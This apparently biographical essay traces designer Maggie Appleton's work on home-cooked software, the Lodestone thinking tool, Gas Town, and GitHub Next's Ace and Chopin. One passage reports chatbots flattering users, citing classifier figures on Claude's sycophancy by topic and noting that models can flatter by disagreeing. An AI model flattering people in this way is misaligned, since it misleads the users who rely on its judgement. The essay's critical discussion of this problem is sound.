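In May 2024, a month before her last day at Elicit, Appleton gave a talk in Berlin about software that no company has a financial reason to build. *Home-Cooked Software and Barefoot Developers* (Appleton, 2024) takes the term "home-cooked" from the writer Robin Sloan, who had made an app for his family to share short videos and compared it to cooking them a meal. In another of her examples, someone whose partner had diabetes built an app to show the most important information, which the partner's glucose monitor didn't display.

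Companies leave such needs unmet because engineers are expensive and investors want fast growth. Appleton said Google Maps will never show tidal patterns, even if a few hundred people badly need them. At the time, almost everyone who could make a home-cooked app was a professional programmer. She thought language models would let "barefoot developers" make them too, meaning people who already build elaborate spreadsheets and Notion pages but stop short of using the command line. The name comes from China's barefoot doctors, villagers whom the government trained in basic medicine from the 1960s.

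Models could already turn a description or a sketch into a working interface, but users still had to set up a database, add logins for multiple people and put the app online. Appleton wanted agents to guide people through these steps and to choose local-first software by default, which keeps data on people's own devices and uses the cloud only to sync them. Without it, she warned, a community might come to depend on an app and then see the subscription fee double. Her future employer, GitHub Next, took up part of this idea in October 2024 with GitHub Spark, according to *Projects*, a list of the team's work. Spark was meant to let anyone create software for themselves, but it ran that software on a managed service.

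### Between Elicit and GitHub

Appleton left Elicit with plans for a research residency at Ink & Switch, an independent lab known for its work on local-first software. It is unclear what came of this. She doesn't list the lab among her jobs, and in her July 2024 log she mentions prototyping language model interfaces but doesn't say where.

That summer she became lead design engineer at Normally, which built early AI prototypes for larger technology companies. A design engineer both designs an interface and writes the code for it. The founders closed the ten-year-old company in January 2025 after client work slowed. Appleton then spent a couple of months at Deep Mirror, a London start-up whose machine learning software suggests new molecules to medicinal chemists (Appleton, 2025). She knew nothing about drug discovery, but found the design problems similar to Elicit's, since chemists also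 had to understand how a model reached its answers.

Appleton took a break from work in March 2025 and advertised for a job starting that September. In *Hire Maggie* (2025), she describes her code as "fast, hacky, and designed to explore ideas" and says that a company's own engineers would write better production code. She wanted a team with people in London and a serious problem to work on, such as drug development, affordable housing or the high cost of good software engineering.

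### Lodestone and flattering chatbots

By then Appleton was also building Lodestone, a set of prototypes named after the natural magnet used in the first compasses. The compass was her example of a tool that builds its user's skill. In an unfinished essay about the project, she asks whether a language model could be such a tool and "help me to think more, not less".

Appleton's first prototype, the Claim Maker, picked out the claims in rough notes. The writer then went through the claims one by one, looking for evidence and strengthening, changing or dropping each claim. Appleton soon abandoned this version because it felt clunky and there is more to an essay than claims and evidence. The second version also labelled a draft's questions, assumptions, causes, consequences and counter-arguments. She planned a third version that would display the same labels as a map of the argument.

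Her own draft shows why such a tool might be useful. Appleton writes that young developers are already less skilled and less employable because everyone depends on AI coding assistants, but she gives no evidence for this. She does cite two studies for her broader worry. In a 2025 Microsoft Research survey of 319 knowledge workers, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. In Michael Gerlich's study of 666 people the same year, frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Both results are correlations, so they could also arise because people who think less critically rely on AI more.

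Lodestone could have the fault it was meant to fix, because a writer may get no better at finding her own assumptions if a model finds them for her. Appleton was happy for a model to do some of this work as long as the interface prompted her to question it. Testing whether that is enough would mean measuring how well people argue without Lodestone after using it for a while. She reported no such test, and in March 2025 she called her thesis "unproven".

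Her essay *A Treatise on AI Chatbots Undermining the Enlightenment* applies the same concern to general chatbots. It responds to a 2025 op-ed by David Bell, a Princeton historian according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. In a passage in Delight Springs' *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025), Bell argues that readers follow a book's lead and put their own convictions at risk, whereas people talking to an AI drive the conversation themselves. Appleton adds that chatbots flatter their users and reward passivity, when they could train people in sceptical judgement. On her site, she sums up her proposal as "more intellectually challenging companions". She doesn't think AI has to make people passive. Hidde de Vries, who works on web accessibility, quotes her view that people have "barely scratched the surface" of AI as an intellectual partner.

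How often chatbots flatter people depends on the subject. When people asked Anthropic's model Claude for personal guidance, an automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to Anthropic figures that Willison (2026) quoted in May. The figures cover one company's model and don't show how it responds to a draft essay. Making chatbots more argumentative might not solve the problem. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a model can also flatter someone by disagreeing, presumably because some people like to feel that they can take criticism. Lodestone's method of checking each claim against evidence seems a better safeguard than a change of tone.

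### GitHub Next and Gas Town

Appleton joined GitHub Next in October 2025. The team's best-known project is GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant it launched in 2021. In November 2026 GitHub Next listed 13 members, including Appleton. By December it had four active projects and 34 archived ones. Copilot is among the archived projects, so an archived project hasn't necessarily failed.

In January 2026, Appleton wrote that agents were all she could "see, read, build, and think about". She said she was tired, but thrilled by how much people had yet to do with existing models.

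Later that month she published *Gas Town’s Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, an essay on Steve Yegge's program for running dozens of agents. Yegge built Gas Town in 17 days without looking at its code. Appleton treats the program as "design fiction", something people make to raise questions about the near future, and admits she had only lightly tried it.

A user of Gas Town gives orders to an agent called the Mayor, which writes no code itself. The Mayor splits the work into small tasks and assigns them to Polecats, agents that each do one job and then disappear. The Witness nudges any that stall. The Refinery adds the finished changes to the main code one at a time and resolves conflicts between them. Agents tend to get worse as a session fills up with text, so Gas Town saves each agent's identity and tasks outside the session. It can then replace the session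 with a fresh one that continues the same work. Appleton expected later tools to copy these patterns, though she thought few people would use Gas Town in earnest.

Her main criticism was that Yegge hadn't designed it. He had kept adding parts until it ran, and her friends found that it suited only the way he thought. She concluded more broadly that when agents write code so quickly, the slow part is deciding what to make and how it should work.

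Appleton guessed that Yegge was spending $2,000 to $5,000 a month. She thought companies would pay $1,000 to $3,000 a month for a better version, or 10–30% of a $120,000 salary, if it made a senior developer two or three times as fast. But she also says that building rarely holds her up. If so, faster building alone wouldn't double what she finishes, which weakens her case for the price.

She thought that whether programmers should still read code depended on the project. An agent can safely do more when it can test its own work, when mistakes have minor consequences and when there is no old code to break. She still checked her agents' changes closely, but expected to do so less over the next year or two. Pike (2026), in *Link*, called the essay "sharp" and highlighted its conclusion that the most valuable tools would help people think clearly.

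### Team agreement as the bottleneck

The essay also briefly discusses several people using agents on the same project. Someone might arrive in the morning to find that one colleague's agent has renamed parts of the database while another's has rewritten the code around it. Appleton gave a talk on this subject in London in early 2026.

Appleton (2026) argues in *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment* that one person with a fleet of agents can't replace a team. By "alignment" she means colleagues' shared understanding of what to build and why, not AI alignment. Agents let each person produce more, but a team still can't build everything, and working on one feature takes time from others. Now that code is easy to produce, she argues, the hard question is whether to build something at all.

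Teams used to settle much of this while someone was writing the code, because the work took long enough for colleagues to comment, catch mistakes and change its direction. Now an agent can turn a written request into a pull request in minutes. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's shared code, which colleagues review before accepting. Many agents write a plan first, but usually only the person running the agent sees it. Colleagues may therefore not learn what the feature is for until they see the pull request, and if they disagree, the agent has already built the wrong thing. Two people may also have built the same feature, or changed the same files in incompatible ways.

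Agents can't solve this by reading the code, because much of the information they need is in people's heads. Appleton's examples include the budget, user research findings and who has the authority to decide.

The conference's written version of Appleton's talk describes her claims about speed and review as observations, not controlled results. They are plausible, but a team could also respond by getting smaller. *The Mythical Agent Month*, published by O'Reilly, cites a formula from Fred Brooks's classic book on software projects, which says that a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate. Ten people make 45 pairs, while three make three. If agents let three people do the work of ten, most of those conversations disappear, although the three still have to reconcile contradictory plans from their agents. Appleton's best answer is that designers, researchers and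 managers know things that programmers don't. A smaller team may therefore know less about what to build.

### A session in Ace

In the talk, Appleton gave the first public demonstration of Ace, a research prototype she had been building with colleagues at GitHub Next. Work in Ace happens in sessions, which are group chats that include teammates and a coding agent. Each session has its own microVM, a small, isolated computer in the cloud, and its own branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the project's main code until someone merges it. Several sessions can therefore run in parallel, while everyone within a session works on the same computer.

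Her example was a calmer version of the news site Hacker News that shows only the top stories from the past three months. She started the app on the cloud computer, opened a live preview beside the chat and asked the agent to turn the colours purple. The preview updated, and the agent saved the change with a short description. She asked for more colour themes. Her colleagues Nate and Idan joined in with screenshots and suggestions, and Nate asked the agent for a teal theme. He didn't need to explain the background, because the agent reads the whole conversation.

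When they were happy with the themes, they created a pull request from inside Ace. The pull request linked to the session, so a reviewer on GitHub could see the discussion behind the code.

For a larger feature that would let readers choose the time period, Appleton first asked the agent for a written plan. The team edited the plan together, as they would a shared document. Nate suggested replacing a row of buttons with a dropdown menu, and Idan updated the requirements. Appleton asked the agent to build the feature only after these changes. The demonstration didn't show the finished feature.

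Ace also had a dashboard that reminded people of unfinished work and summarised what their colleagues had been doing. This part interested Appleton most. She hoped that agents would eventually bring in the right person at the right time, such as the original author of a feature that someone was about to change.

### Help or noise

A shared workspace can also give people more to read. One reader of Appleton's talk compared the likely result to a Slack channel that gets 100 automated messages a day, only one of them important. Ace's summaries are meant to prevent this, but they can leave out the important message. Appleton recognised the danger and saw connecting people without annoying them as the real challenge.

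The evidence on either side is thin. Appleton said that her team asked each other for opinions more often in Ace and learned from seeing how colleagues prompted agents. But the team was small and senior, and had built the tool. She could imagine junior programmers not wanting senior ones to see their questions, and the team planned to add private sessions. She also wasn't sure that the shared conversation improved the agents' work. GitHub Next planned to test Ace with a few thousand people, which would have been much stronger evidence, but it reported no results in its later accounts of Ace.

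The team had tried shared workspaces before, with Collaborative Workspaces in 2022 and Realtime GitHub in 2023, and archived both. Those projects came before today's coding agents, so they are weak evidence of whether Ace would have worked.

### From Ace to Chopin

GitHub Next later paused Ace "until further notice". It announced this in *Chopin*, which introduces a smaller, open-source successor and describes Ace as complex and hard to ship. Chopin came out after Appleton's talk and before December 2026, when the team listed it among its four active projects and did not list Ace.

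Chopin is a shared editor for writing plans with colleagues and agents. GitHub Next built it to address four problems with existing planning tools:

1. Interactivity: an agent often presents a long plan that people can only accept or reject. Chopin lets them edit it directly and comment on any passage, and the agent can then revise that passage.
2. Collaboration: people usually plan alone with an agent. In Chopin, anyone with access to the project's code can join in.
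3. Decision ownership: a finished plan doesn't show whether a person or an agent made each choice. Chopin keeps a log of decisions and links them to the relevant parts of the plan.
4. Visual explanation: agents write far faster than people read. GitHub Next puts the ratio at 15 to 1, though its own figures of 4,500 and 238 words a minute make it nearly 19 to 1. Chopin plans can include diagrams and charts.

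Chopin keeps the part of Ace that helps a team agree before work starts, but it separates planning from building, which Appleton had said were now one continuous cycle and belonged in the same place. A team finishes its plan and hands it to a separate coding agent, so people who discover what they want only after trying a working version have to go back to the plan. GitHub Next advised people not to use Chopin yet, but said that another GitHub team was working on shared planning documents for the main site.

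Ace has also returned as GitHub Next's open-source *ace*, which runs on users' own Macs and connects them over a private network. This version probably came after Chopin, since GitHub Next didn't mention it when announcing the pause. Ace no longer has a central service, and each team can keep its conversations and code on its own machines, which is closer to the local-first software Appleton had recommended in 2024. Unlike the original's channels, a channel on someone's Mac goes offline when the Mac sleeps, unless the team sets up its own cloud channel. The agents also no longer work in a sealed environment. They work directly on that person's computer and can change files beyond the project. GitHub Next warns people to share access only with colleagues they would trust with the machine.

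Appleton's role in Chopin and the local version of Ace is unconfirmed. She was on the team, and the case for Chopin closely follows her talk, including the complaint that building software is not a "single-player game". The section on diagrams also fits her background in illustration. But colleagues who had worked with her on Ace could have written either.

### Agents and unpaid work

In August 2026 Appleton turned her attention from agents for programmers to agents for housework. She hoped they would reduce the mental effort of running a home, as washing machines had reduced the physical effort. An agent that was always on could plan meals, order groceries, contact roofers and keep track of the family calendar. But it would need access to someone's email, calendar and debit card. She didn't think anyone could set this up safely yet, and called it a "check back next year" technology.

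She was more doubtful about predictions that AI would leave people with nothing to do. She accepted that agents could take over much repetitive office work, including a good deal of software development. But people would still need to care for children and the elderly, repair homes and adapt cities to a changing climate. Women have historically done much of the care work for free, and economic measures such as GDP leave out this unpaid work. Appleton was confident that neither current nor near-future robots could do these jobs, though she gave no evidence.

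She thought people needed this work but couldn't or wouldn't pay enough for it. In her 2024 talk, she had described a similar gap in software, where useful apps went unmade because nobody could profit from them. Cheaper code might make those apps viable, but it won't cover carers' wages. The one remedy she mentioned was a universal basic income funded by heavy taxes on tokens, the units of text that language models process. She was still trying to understand the economics, and had started listening to Ha-Joon Chang's *Economics: The User's Guide*.
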